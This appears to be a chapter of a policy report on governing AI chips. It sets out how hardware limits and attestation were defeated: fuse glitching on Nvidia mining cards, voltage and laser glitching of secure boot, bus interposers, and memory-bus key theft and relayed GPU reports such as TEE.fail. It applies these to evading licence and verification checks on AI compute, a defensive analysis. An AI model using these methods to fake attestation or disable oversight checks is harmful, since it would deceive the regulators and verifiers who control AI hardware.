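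The underlying cause appears to have been a flaw in signed security firmware. In *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, Kate (2026) credits earlier research by Jon Pry, whose paper describes how to defeat a protection in a GPU's security co-processor. A signature check does not protect against such a flaw, because the manufacturer itself signed the faulty code.

*Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, includes measurements from that July of eight unlocked cards. Their 32-bit multiply-add speed was 12.6 trillion operations a second, about 32 times the locked speed, and all eight passed a test of their 64 GB of memory. Together they ran GLM-5.2, a language model with 744 billion parameters, at about 30 tokens (pieces of words) a second.

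Some limits remained. Calculations with 8-bit integers (INT8), which many AI programs use to save time and memory, ran at 44 trillion operations a second. That was almost four times slower than the card's 16-bit calculations, whereas an A100 runs INT8 calculations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The card's connection to the computer still ran at about 1 GB a second, and NVLink still did not work.

The slow connections restrict training more than running a finished model, because training a large model requires GPUs to exchange far more data. In the forum's tests of running a model, each card held part of it and passed only a small intermediate result to the next. The software unlock therefore made cheap mining cards useful for running AI models, though they remained poor for training them.

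### The attack on the fuses

In November 2026 Kate got past the fuses as well. Injecting faults through the card's voltage let Kate burn more fuses on the GA100 die to turn disabled parts back on. An attacker needs physical access to the card but does not have to open the chip. Kate told Nvidia before publishing, and decided to publish after another researcher independently found the same flaw.

Nine of the ten 8 GB cards that Kate examined had 80 GB of usable memory, and the tenth had 64 GB. The altered cards had between 120 and 126 working cores. A retail A100 has 108, because Nvidia turns off some cores on every A100 so that it can also use dies with a few defects. Two altered cards communicated over NVLink, and one sent data to its computer at 13 GB a second.

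On one test of 16-bit arithmetic, an altered card reached 85.9 trillion operations a second, compared with 72.5 trillion for a retail A100 and 50.1 trillion for a card with only the software unlock. Amir (2026) cautioned in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* that the comparison with the A100 rests on this single benchmark. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* that the benchmark does not measure the GPU's tensor cores, the specialised units that do most AI calculations. Kate's INT8 result does not measure them either, so it does not show whether their INT8 limit is gone.

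The equipment cost about $8 to $10, according to *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026), though a mistake could permanently ruin the card. Five days after Kate's article appeared, a hobbyist who had used AI coding tools reported reaching 80 GB in just under 15 hours. Some owners who tried it later that month succeeded and others failed, according to Popular AI.

Ansari's tiers assign fault injection to well-resourced groups. That may be right for finding a new attack, but once someone publishes the method, an amateur can repeat it. If a governed chip's security depends on fault injection being expensive, far more people could attack it than the tiers imply.

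### How each kind of limit held

| Feature of the 8 GB card | As sold | After the software unlock | After the fuse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 8 GB | 64 GB | 80 GB on nine of ten cards |
| 32-bit multiply-add operations | 0.39 trillion a second | 12.6 trillion a second | 22.8 trillion a second |
| Working cores | 70 | 70 | 120 to 126 |
| Data rate to the computer | 0.85 GB a second | About 1 GB a second without board changes | 13 GB a second |
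| NVLink | No | No | Yes, between two cards |

The speeds come from different test programs, so small differences between them mean little.

The software limits lasted about five years, probably more because demand for the card was low than because the limits were strong. Once Ethereum no longer needed miners, the CMP 170HX was worth little and few people had a reason to attack it. Demand for AI hardware and a memory shortage changed that in 2026. When the limits failed, they failed for every compatible card, because owners could copy the unlock for free.

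Attackers defeated the fuses about four months after the software unlock appeared. Each card still needs its own attack, which ruins some cards. In the earlier cost formula, *F* + *cn*, the per-card cost *c* is close to zero for the software unlock. For the fuse attack, it is perhaps a few hours' labour plus the cost of ruined cards. An organisation that wanted thousands of cards could still afford that.

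The missing parts were never a secret. According to the 2023 review, the extra data lanes were easy to restore, but doing so was not worth the trouble while each lane remained slow. Removing this limit requires soldering each board, so nobody can publish a file that removes it everywhere. But owners can buy cards with the soldering already done, as one participant in the forum discussion did. Leaving off parts is most useful when combined with a limit on the die, because the owner then has to defeat both.

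Owners could not get around missing or defective memory. Kate found that some of the 10 GB cards contain only about 40 GB of physical memory. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* repeated a report that these cards could reach 80 GB. According to Popular AI, they could be made to display that figure, but programs froze or produced errors when they used more than about 40 GB.

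Kate also criticised Nvidia's use of fuses. Burning a fuse is permanent, so it should only ever add restrictions, but on the GA100, burning more fuses can remove restrictions. Caliptra's fuse for disabling rollback protection has the same weakness. A governed chip with a fuse like that would be exposed to any attack that lets the owner burn fuses, no matter how well it protected its rollback counter.

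### What the lock was worth

Resale prices give a rough measure of what owners gained. By 2023 Chinese sellers were offering the CMP 170HX for $400 to $500, according to *All GB/s without FLOPS*. Participants in the Nvidia forum discussion recalled prices of $150 to $200 shortly before the software unlock, and $600 on the day it became public. One participant then bought ten cards at about $1,100 each, and another put the average eBay price at $1,300 or more. Some sellers cancelled orders or asked for double the price.

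*Старенькие майнинговые карты Nvidia CMP 170HX взлетели в цене на порядок* (MPAK, 2026, in Russian) reported that the price had risen about tenfold by 8 August. Digital Citizen found listings between $1,200 and $2,000. Removing the software limits had therefore added roughly $1,000 to each card's value, far more than the equipment for the later attack on the fuses cost.

### The A800 claim

In 2022 Nvidia made a similar promise to a government. New US export rules applied to chips like the A100, which could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB a second. Nvidia responded by offering Chinese customers the A800, which reduced this to 400 GB a second and left the other main specifications almost unchanged. A spokesperson said the chip performs below the threshold "and cannot be programmed to exceed it", according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*.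 HotHardware compared the restriction to the mining limiter.

Kate's results cast doubt on this claim but do not refute it. The A800 is a modified A100, and the fuse attack worked on the A100's die. It also restored NVLink, the connection that Nvidia slowed on the A800. But Kate tested mining cards, and the results do not show which mechanism limits the A800. The same attack might work if the limit comes from a fuse and burning more fuses can relax it. It might not work if the limit comes from a fuse that can only add restrictions, or from something physically missing.

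Nvidia's wording is also narrow. The statement would still be true of an A800 that no software could speed up, even if its owner could change the fuses with a voltage glitch. A regulator relying on such a limit would need a broader assurance that covers physical attacks and includes the cost of each.

Nvidia has continued to sell restricted products for China. The RTX 5090D, a gaming card for that market, limits AI work, cryptocurrency work and the use of several cards together, according to a Tom's Hardware headline.

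### How a governed AI chip would differ

Nvidia had only a modest incentive to make the gaming limiter perfect. It wanted to keep gamers supplied and sell miners separate products, but it earned money from a gaming card whoever bought it. It had a stronger incentive to protect the limits on the CMP 170HX, since an unlocked card could replace an A100 that Nvidia might otherwise sell. If the limit on a governed chip were broken, most of the harm would fall on people other than the chipmaker, so the law would have to give the chipmaker a reason to make the limit secure, through penalties or the loss of permission to export.

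Attackers would also have more to gain from bypassing limits on data-centre GPUs than on mining cards. On Smith's figure of $5 a day, doubling an RTX 3060's mining speed was worth at least $2.50 a day, or about $900 a year if prices held. Current data-centre GPUs sell for tens of thousands of dollars, and a state might value access to them well above the market price. Such attackers would have little reason to publish their methods, let alone warn Nvidia as Kate did. Well-funded attackers may therefore be able to do more than the public record on mining cards suggests.

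A governed chip could have much better protection than these cards. The H100 has a newer root of trust and can attest to its firmware, whereas no outside verifier checked the mining cards. A verifier could detect a CMP 170HX altered to have 80 GB of memory by comparing the reported amount with the expected 8 GB, unless the attack also let the owner falsify the report. Kate's attack is on the older GA100 and is not evidence that the H100 has the same flaw.

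Outsiders cannot easily check whether the newer design is strong enough. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's GPU confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect. The CMP 170HX also looked secure to a knowledgeable owner in 2023, when nobody had publicly broken its firmware protection.

Nvidia's power over updates gave it little control over miners, who could keep running an old driver as long as it worked. AI developers depend more on new software, because new models often need it. The unlocks also need maintenance. The developer of the original CMP 170HX software unlock stopped work in late November 2026, and Popular AI advised owners to check compatibility before updating their drivers. But volunteers have since taken over, and someone who wants to run one particular model can keep using a working machine without updating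 it.

The RTX 3060 needed nothing further from Nvidia once its owner had installed the faulty driver. But under Petrie's licensing scheme, a chip would stop working when its licence ran out, so its owner would need a new licence file from the regulator every few days or weeks, unless they could disable the licence check.

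## Glitching the signature check

An owner can disable a licence check by getting the chip to accept firmware that doesn't contain one. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on secure boot is to load altered firmware and briefly disturb the chip's voltage while it checks the signature. This is a form of fault injection, or glitching. Kate's attack on the mining cards also used glitching, but against fuses.

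### How a correct check gives the wrong answer

A chip works in short steps set by its clock. In each step, signals pass through a chain of transistors and have to settle before the next tick, when the chip stores the result. Transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, so during a brief voltage dip some signals arrive late and the chip stores a wrong value. Lu (2019), in *Injecting Software Vulnerabilities with Voltage Glitching*, calls this a timing violation. If the wrong value is part of an instruction, the processor may skip that instruction or run a different one.

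A signature check involves a lot of mathematics but ends in a yes or no, and a single instruction may act on that result. Typically, this instruction sends the processor to an error routine if the signature is bad, and the code just after it starts the firmware. If a glitch makes the processor skip this instruction, the firmware starts anyway. The attacker needs neither the maker's key nor a software bug, because the attack makes the processor fail to follow a correct program. A software update may not help much, since the earliest start-up code is in read-only memory.

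### Two attacks from 2021

Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, attacked the Tegra X2, a 2016 Nvidia processor used in Tesla's driver-assistance system and Mercedes dashboards. They had physical access to the board, altered its power circuitry and used cheap, widely available equipment. They targeted a check that runs before any signature check. The X2's read-only code includes a factory loader that runs whatever code it receives, signed or not, and fuses disable this loader in the chips Nvidia sells. The start-up code reads two fuse settings, and making it take the wrong branch at either one enabled the loader.

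The first success took about eight hours of automated tries. After that, the attack always worked within ten seconds and usually within two. Bittner and colleagues could then run their own code with the highest privileges, and copied the start-up code and the keys that decrypt later firmware. Nvidia reproduced the attack, confirmed that it also affected earlier Tegra chips, and said that all newer ones had countermeasures.

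*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Krachenfels and two colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on the AMD Secure Processor, a target closer to a governed AI chip. This security co-processor inside AMD's server processors manages the keys that encrypt cloud customers' data in memory, and it signs attestation reports. At start-up, it loads AMD's public key from a memory chip on the board and compares the key's hash with a stored one. The attackers substituted their own key and glitched the comparison, so the processor accepted the key and then any firmware they had signed with it.

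The equipment cost about $42. With the best settings, the attack worked about once in 509 tries on Zen 1, the oldest of the three processor generations tested, and once in 776 on Zen 3, the newest. The Zen 3 figure is based on only six successes. At about 1,100 tries an hour, the reported average time to a success ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3.

The attackers extracted the secrets behind the processor's attestation keys, so they could then sign false reports on any computer, without the processor. AMD had tried to limit the damage from stolen keys by tying each key to a firmware version. In simplified form, the processor starts with a secret and hashes it 255 − *v* times to get the key for version *v*. Nobody can reverse a hash, so someone who steals the key for version 10 can work out the keys for versions 9 and below, but not for version 11. The attackers got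 around this by labelling their own firmware version 255, which gave them the secret from which all the other keys are derived. Even a verifier who insisted on the latest firmware would have accepted their reports.

AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement about the attack at the time. In August 2023 it responded to related work from the same university with a bulletin titled *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*. In it, AMD lists consumer processors up to Zen 3 as affected and says physical attacks are outside the threat model for those products. AMD suggested only that computer makers look into a protection elsewhere on the board, and the bulletin describes no change to later processors.

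### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose a glitch defeats a check once in 1,000 tries and each try takes two seconds. The attacker will succeed after about 33 minutes on average, which is similar to the AMD results. If the chip makes two independent checks and the attacker must defeat both in the same try, the chance falls to one in a million and the average wait rises to 23 days, or 63 years with three checks.

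These figures collapse if the faults are not independent. What matters is how likely the second check is to fail when the first one has:

| Chance that the second check also fails | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 23 days |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 days |
| 1 in 10 | 5.6 hours |
| 1 in 2 | 67 minutes |
| Certain | 33 minutes |

Two checks on one chip usually share a processor and power supply, so a disturbance that fools one will probably work on the other, and a single long voltage dip may cover both. A fault can also corrupt the data before either check reads it, so that both reach the same wrong answer. A second check helps only if the attacker has to defeat both. In the Tegra X2, taking the wrong branch at either of two points was enough, so the second point gave the attacker another opportunity.

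A 2026 attack on Microsoft's original Xbox One, which had resisted attacks for 12 years, needed two separate glitches. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains that Microsoft could update almost all of the console's software, but not the start-up code of its security processor. The researcher Markus Gaasedelen used one glitch to skip the step that sets up memory protection and another to divert the processor to data he had supplied. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, each glitch worked about 1% of the time, so the pair worked about once in 10,000 tries. At two seconds a try, that would take 5.6 hours. Making each glitch ten times more reliable makes a two-glitch attack 100 times faster, so attackers have good reason to tune them. Gaasedelen needed millions of tries to find reliable settings.

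### A chip built to resist glitches

The RP2350, a small processor that Raspberry Pi released in August 2024, has glitch detectors and a co-processor that protects critical start-up code with extra checks and random delays. Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip within a month. Nobody did, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that four valid entries each received the full $20,000. Hextree, a security company that Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) describe all five attacks in *Security through Transparency*.

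In one of the five attacks, the security company IOActive used a focused ion beam instead of a glitch to read stored bits directly from the silicon, although it could not yet tell some neighbouring bits apart. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of renting the machine and an operator at $400 to $600 an hour, for several days per chip. The other four attacks glitched the chip with voltage, electromagnetic pulses or a laser, and they show where the usual defences fall short.

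Kévin Courdesses used a laser to make the chip hash a genuine signed program instead of the unsigned one it was about to run, so the signature check worked correctly and passed. Repeating only the final comparison would not have caught this, because the chip needed to repeat the hash on the program it was about to run. Marius Muench found a different gap. The code that receives restart commands was protected against faults, but the function it called did not check its inputs, and skipping one instruction in that function was enough to get past the protection.

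If random delays spread the check over 100 equally likely moments, an attacker who has to guess the moment will need about 100 times as many tries. In the example above, 33 minutes would become 2.3 days. But Hextree found that an attacker could measure the RP2350's random delays from outside the chip. Gaasedelen also timed his glitches despite the Xbox One's random delays, using its power consumption and other signals.

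**Voltage and clock sensors.** Each of the RP2350's four glitch detectors compares two small storage circuits that should always agree, according to IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures*. A glitch that upsets one of them triggers the alarm. At the highest sensitivity, the detectors caught many voltage glitches but missed enough to leave an attack feasible. Electromagnetic pulses and lasers can disturb a small area of the chip without triggering the detectors. Attackers can also target signals other than voltage. They got past a signature check on the older Xbox 360 with a very short pulse on the processor's reset line, so a chip needs to monitor its clock and reset signals too.

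**Safe default values.** If 0 means "refuse" and 1 means "allow", flipping one bit changes the result. A safer design uses two long patterns that differ in many bits and treats anything else as a refusal. The RP2350 has a related flaw. To detect power faults, it reads a known value alongside its security settings. Aedan Cullen found that a well-timed power cut made the memory keep returning this value in place of the real settings. Read as a setting, the value happened to allow debugging, which gives an outsider access to the chip's internals. A value that meant "debugging off" would have made the attack much less useful.

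**Limits on failed starts.** The AMD attack could make only about 1,100 tries an hour because the board needed roughly three seconds between resets. If the chip enforced a ten-minute wait after each failed start, 1,000 tries would take about a week. If it locked permanently after ten failures, an attacker whose glitch works once in 1,000 tries would have about a 1% chance per chip, and would also run out of chips to practise on. The Zen 3 experiments took 486,695 tries, which at ten per chip would have used up almost 49,000 processors. To enforce either limit, the chip has to record a failure before the check and erase it only if the check passes. Otherwise, the attacker could cut the power before the failure is recorded. A delay is more practical than permanent locking, which could also disable the chips of honest owners with unreliable power.

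Raspberry Pi said the challenge had lowered its estimates of how well its detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults, and how much a laser attack costs. It then strengthened the start-up code and changed the memory that stores the settings.

In November 2026, Plin defeated the repaired chip even though its detectors were set to maximum sensitivity (*Shoot on (Core)Sight*, 2026). The chip stores eight copies of its "debugging off" setting, and any three are enough to keep debugging off. But while the chip is running, a single register with no such protection can override the setting. Plin used a laser to change two bits in that register and then read out a test secret. Regaining debug access took as little as five seconds after calibration, but the laser setup cost about $250,000, and exposing the silicon required destructive preparation. Plin tested only one chip. A governed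 AI chip could have the same weakness if it recorded licences carefully in fuses but one unprotected bit controlled whether the processor could run.

Other measures work outside the chip or limit what an attacker gains from a successful glitch. Nvidia suggested covering sensitive parts of the board with resin or metal shielding, though Bittner and colleagues point out that an attacker could move the chip to a custom board. Buhren and Krachenfels proposed deriving the attestation key from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. An attacker's firmware would then produce a key that no verifier recognises, but every harmless update would also change the key.

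### Thousands of checks on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design uses thousands of security blocks so that one glitch cannot disable the whole licensing scheme. Each block checks its own licence and controls a small but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block's usage allowance is zero at power-on, increases with a valid licence, and falls as the block works. If an attacker unlocked only some of the blocks, the chip would produce faulty results.

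Petrie argues that a glitching attacker would have to fool thousands of separate circuit blocks. Each block would also make its check at a random time, and a glitch detector could reset the block's allowance. The detectors may matter more than the number of blocks, because the attacker doesn't have to fool every block in the same try, which would be hopeless with 10,000 independent blocks. A block that has accepted a false licence keeps its allowance until it does some work, so the attacker could leave it idle while trying to fool the rest.

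If each dip in the shared power supply has a 1-in-1,000 chance of fooling any given block, and fooled blocks stay fooled, then fooling all 10,000 would take about 9,800 tries on average, or five and a half hours at two seconds per try. If the attacker had to target the blocks one at a time, perhaps with a laser, it would take about 231 days at the same odds. Random timing would make the shared-supply attack take longer, and reliable detectors would keep erasing the attacker's progress. However, the RP2350's detectors missed some glitches, which supports Ansari's doubts about such small blocks.

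The blocks would take up little space, since 10,000 of them would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the number in an H100. Design and operation pose bigger problems. The blocks would complicate the chip's layout, and a flaw in them could stop legitimate work. Each licence request would send about 10 kB of random-looking data out of the data centre, which could worry operators who keep their machines offline for secrecy.

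Petrie describes no prototype, so nobody has measured how often a glitch would defeat a block's signature check. Deployment would also be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in governance hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when the chipmaker starts work.

### One chip or every chip

AMD argues that glitching works only on individual units and needs prolonged physical access. That is true of the fault itself, which the attacker usually has to repeat on every chip and at every start. It is not always true of what the attacker gains:

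| Target | Does the attacker have to repeat the fault? | What could help against other devices |
|---|---|---|
| Tegra X2 | At every start, usually for under two seconds | Start-up code and decryption keys, which help in finding bugs |
| AMD Secure Processor | At every start to run altered firmware; not to forge reports with an extracted key | False attestation reports for other machines |
| Xbox One | At every start | Decrypted firmware |
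| Repaired RP2350 | After every full reset | Knowledge of where to aim the laser |

A small implant on the board can repeat the fault automatically at every start, as hackers showed with the Nintendo Switch. A server that restarted once a week and took 46.5 minutes to glitch each time would lose less than 0.5% of its running time.

If a governed AI chip were as vulnerable to glitching as AMD's processors were in 2021, the equipment to glitch 10,000 of them would cost about $420,000. Buhren and Krachenfels needed just under four hours to prepare their Zen 3 system. At four hours each, 10,000 chips would take 20 technicians about a year. That is a substantial project, but it would cost far less than 10,000 current data-centre GPUs, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars in total. Better protection would raise the cost of the attack, and an attack that required a $250,000 laser and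 destructive preparation of every chip would be much harder to scale.

A glitch is more dangerous when it reveals something every chip shares. Researchers used glitches to copy the start-up code of the Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch, and then found a bug in it that let them run unsigned software. Nintendo and Nvidia could not repair the code in consoles already sold. In the cost formula *F* + *cn*, the glitch was part of the fixed cost *F*, and the bug brought the per-device cost *c* close to zero.

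How much a chip owner can fake with a stolen attestation key depends on what the verifier checks. If the verifier checks only that each report comes from some genuine chip, the owner can use one key to sign reports for any number of machines. If the verifier keeps a register and expects a separate report from each chip, a stolen key lets the owner lie about only one chip, and an owner with 10,000 registered chips would have to extract 10,000 keys to lie about them all.

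## Devices that listen on the board's wires

An owner can also try to extract an attestation key without disturbing the chip. Components on a board exchange data over exposed wires and through sockets, where an owner can fit a bus interposer to read or change the signals. Even if the components at both ends work exactly as their makers intended, they can still expose secret data or accept false data.

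### The TPM

Many computers have a discrete Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the motherboard. As the computer starts, its firmware sends the TPM a hash of each piece of software it is about to run. The TPM combines these hashes in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. The TPM can then sign the registers' contents as evidence of which software started, or release a stored key only if the registers hold the expected values.

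BitLocker, the disk encryption in Microsoft Windows, uses the TPM to store a key. In a common configuration, the TPM releases the key at start-up without any user input, and the key travels to the processor unencrypted. Researchers have repeatedly read it from the wires and decrypted the disk. In these demonstrations, the TPM worked as designed and released the key to the approved software, but the interposer copied the key on the way.

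An interposer that changes signals can replace the hashes on their way to the TPM. The computer can then run altered software while the TPM signs a report describing the approved version. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) lists interception between the host and the TPM as a threat to a verifier.

The usual remedies suit a laptop better than a governed chip:

- **Encrypted sessions** hide the key from a device that only listens. To stop one that changes signals, the processor must also confirm that it is talking to the genuine TPM. Neither helps if the owner controls the software at the processor's end, because that software receives the decrypted key.
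- **A PIN** stops a thief, since the TPM will not release the key without it. The owner of a governed chip knows the PIN.
- **A TPM inside the processor** has no exposed wires to tap. It is still open to glitching, the subject of AMD's 2023 bulletin.

### How encrypted memory leaks

A server's main memory is a bigger target than its TPM. It sits on removable modules because terabytes of data do not fit on the processor's die. A trusted execution environment therefore encrypts data before it leaves the processor. Intel's SGX protects part of a program this way. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others.

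Nobody has broken the cipher these systems use. The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic. If *K* is the key, *A* the memory address and *D* the data, the processor stores

*C* = *E*(*K*, *A*, *D*).

The ciphertext depends only on the data, the address and the key, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address. Someone watching the wires sees one of two ciphertexts each time. Once they learn which one means "yes", they can read every later answer without the key.

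Signing software leaks something more valuable, its private key. The signature method it uses needs a new secret number for each signature, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the key. To save time, the software looks up precomputed values in a small table, and the secret number determines which ones. An observer can match ciphertexts to work out which values the software used, and from them the secret number.

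### What TEE.fail recovered

In *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this leak to extract an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation. Earlier work had put the cost of tapping server memory at about $170,000. They tapped DDR5, the newest generation of server memory, for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment.

The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, both of which a server's owner already has. The equipment could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the researchers used the operating system to steer the data they wanted onto that channel. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase and that the attacker can remove it after the attack.

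The results differed between the two chipmakers. On Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys, which let them sign SGX and TDX reports for software running with no protection. The machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a verifier would have had no reason to doubt it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as platforms the research applies to.

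On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, researchers extracted signing keys that belonged to software inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key. One reason for the difference, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), is that SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them. AMD had added a feature to Zen 5 that hides ciphertext from hostile software on the same server, but it did not hide ciphertext from a device on the board's wires.

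Chuang and colleagues also attacked a copy of the set-up behind Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX for privacy. All of its validators, the computers that process transactions, share one master key. The researchers could extract a key from a single node, use it to obtain the master key, and decrypt the whole network's confidential data.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

WireTap and Battering RAM, two related attacks on the older DDR4 memory, appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail. WireTap came from largely the same researchers as TEE.fail, and Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham.

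| Attack | Memory | Method | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Passive: reads encrypted traffic | Under $1,000 | Broke Intel SGX attestation |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Active: redirects memory addresses | Under €50 | Extracted protected data from Intel SGX and AMD SEV |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Passive: reads encrypted traffic | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and software's keys on AMD |

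The WireTap figures are from SecurityWeek and those for Battering RAM from KU Leuven.

Battering RAM's interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, so an attacker can use one address to reach data that the processor protects under the other. The same team produced a similar effect in 2024 with an attack called BadRAM, and Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicate addresses at start-up. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that Battering RAM evades this check. The interposer behaves normally while the computer starts and redirects addresses later. A governed chip that inspected its surroundings only at start-up would have the same weakness.

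KU Leuven says someone with access to the motherboard can carry out the attack without leaving a trace. That is a problem for Ansari's approach to state adversaries, which relies on inspectors finding evidence of tampering. An owner could remove the interposer before an inspection and keep the stolen key.

### A genuine report from the wrong GPU

Nvidia's GPUs are harder to tap directly. The H100's memory is inside the GPU's package, and Nvidia leaves it unencrypted because its threat model excludes attackers who open the package, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia treats the connection between the GPU and the host processor as hostile and encrypts the data that crosses it. On Blackwell servers, it also encrypts the NVLink connections between GPUs (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*,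 2026).

Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves the queue information around them readable and modifiable. An attacker might therefore be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands they can't read.

TEE.fail attacked the host, so it did not need those gaps. Nvidia's confidential computing works only alongside a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. Software in that virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU, checks the certificates behind it, and compares up to 64 measurements of firmware and settings with Nvidia's reference values. A remote customer has to trust the virtual machine before trusting the result of these checks.

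With a stolen Intel key, an attacker can run a virtual machine without protection and still present a valid Intel report that it is protected. The attacker also needs a GPU report, and Chuang and colleagues found that an attacker could use one from a different computer without owning the GPU. The report identified a genuine GPU in protected mode, but nothing tied it to the virtual machine that presented it. They demonstrated this with two applications, a programming notebook and a chatbot interface, which passed Nvidia's attestation while running without protection.

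This is a relay attack, and it is hard to spot because the borrowed report is true. A real Nvidia GPU produced the report and was running the firmware it listed, but a different GPU was doing the customer's work. Petrie's 2025 design includes a fresh random number in each exchange to defend against the reuse of old replies. This does not stop a relay attack, because the attacker can pass the number to the borrowed GPU and send back its answer.

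An owner of AI chips could use the same trick to have a few compliant GPUs answer a verifier's checks on behalf of a large cluster where no rule is in force. A register of individual GPUs limits this, as it limits the use of a stolen key. But the owner could still falsely claim that a training run took place on the registered GPUs when it happened elsewhere. To detect this, the verifier needs evidence that ties the work to the chip that did it.

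Relaying messages is a poor way to beat location checks that time a chip's replies. If a chip is in China and its owner relays the messages through Malaysia, the extra distance delays the replies, so the chip appears farther from Malaysia than a local one would. A stolen key is a much greater danger, because a computer in Malaysia could use it to sign replies immediately while the real chip worked in China. TEE.fail extracted no Nvidia key, so it did not make this possible for the H100.

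How much work the attack takes at scale depends on what the verifier records about the hosts. Ten thousand H100s, with eight per server, fill 1,250 servers. If the verifier accepts any genuine Intel host, one stolen key is enough for all of them. If it registers every host, the owner needs at least 1,250 keys. Even at an hour per server, one technician reusing the same equipment could collect them in about 31 working weeks. Sakurai notes that attestation keys change with each security update, so the owner might have to collect them again.

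### Why the vendors exclude physical attacks

Neither Intel nor AMD treated TEE.fail as a flaw to repair. Intel said the research did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company planned no mitigation, for the same reason. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs. Physical controls do reduce that risk, but TEE.fail defeated TDX.

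The companies have not always made this limit clear to buyers. Goodin found Nvidia claiming protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and counted more than a dozen other organisations that gave confusing or false descriptions. Schneier (2025) argues in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat these environments should protect against, because they are supposed to separate the company that runs a chip from the one that secures it and from the customer whose data is on it.

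The exclusion is still reasonable for most customers of a large cloud company. The company guards the building, so they worry mainly about other customers, intruders and administrators who misuse their software access. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. The customer has to trust two companies instead of one, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, but both have good reasons to act honestly.

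A verifier checking a governed chip cannot rely on this argument, because the party guarding the building is the one under suspicion. A company hiding a training run or a state evading a treaty may value tampering far more than its reputation with cloud customers. Goodin raises the related problem that a government might order even a reputable provider to attack its own servers.

Some blockchain networks were already in the verifier's position, because they let strangers join with their own servers as long as the servers presented valid attestation reports. One of them, BuilderNet, uses TDX to stop operators from spying on the transactions they process, which are worth millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator with a stolen key could read those transactions and profit from them undetected. After WireTap, Secret Network stopped accepting new nodes and kept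 a list of trusted ones, which in effect meant trusting the owners again.

TEE.fail supports Ansari's judgement that no attestation is yet strong enough to withstand a state. It also shows that a governed GPU's security can fail because of an ordinary processor next to it that the GPU's designers did not make.

### Proving who has the machine

No fix for the affected processors became available in 2026. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption engine in existing chips. Sakurai wrote in September that it was unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

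Intel has instead begun to support statements about who owns a machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) sets out a draft format for them. The owner signs a certificate containing the platform's unique number, and a customer checks that the same number appears in the evidence behind the attestation report. A customer who expects a server in a major cloud company's data centre can then reject one held by an attacker. AMD offers registered cloud companies a similar assurance through special attestation keys. Sakurai's TEE Anchor serves the same purpose for Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and adds about five milliseconds to a check on an Intel processor.

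These certificates do little against a dishonest owner, because the owner would sign them. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. An inspectorate could sign the certificates instead, covering the processors at sites it had visited and cancelling a certificate when a machine left its site.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, already works somewhat like this. Its methods include having members witness a machine in person and attaching tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each addition. Sakurai considers the cost of these steps a drawback, but the extra cost might be small for a treaty that already provides for site visits. The harder problem is that the owner could still fit an interposer to a certified server between visits, unless seals or cameras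 would reveal it.

### What better protection would cost

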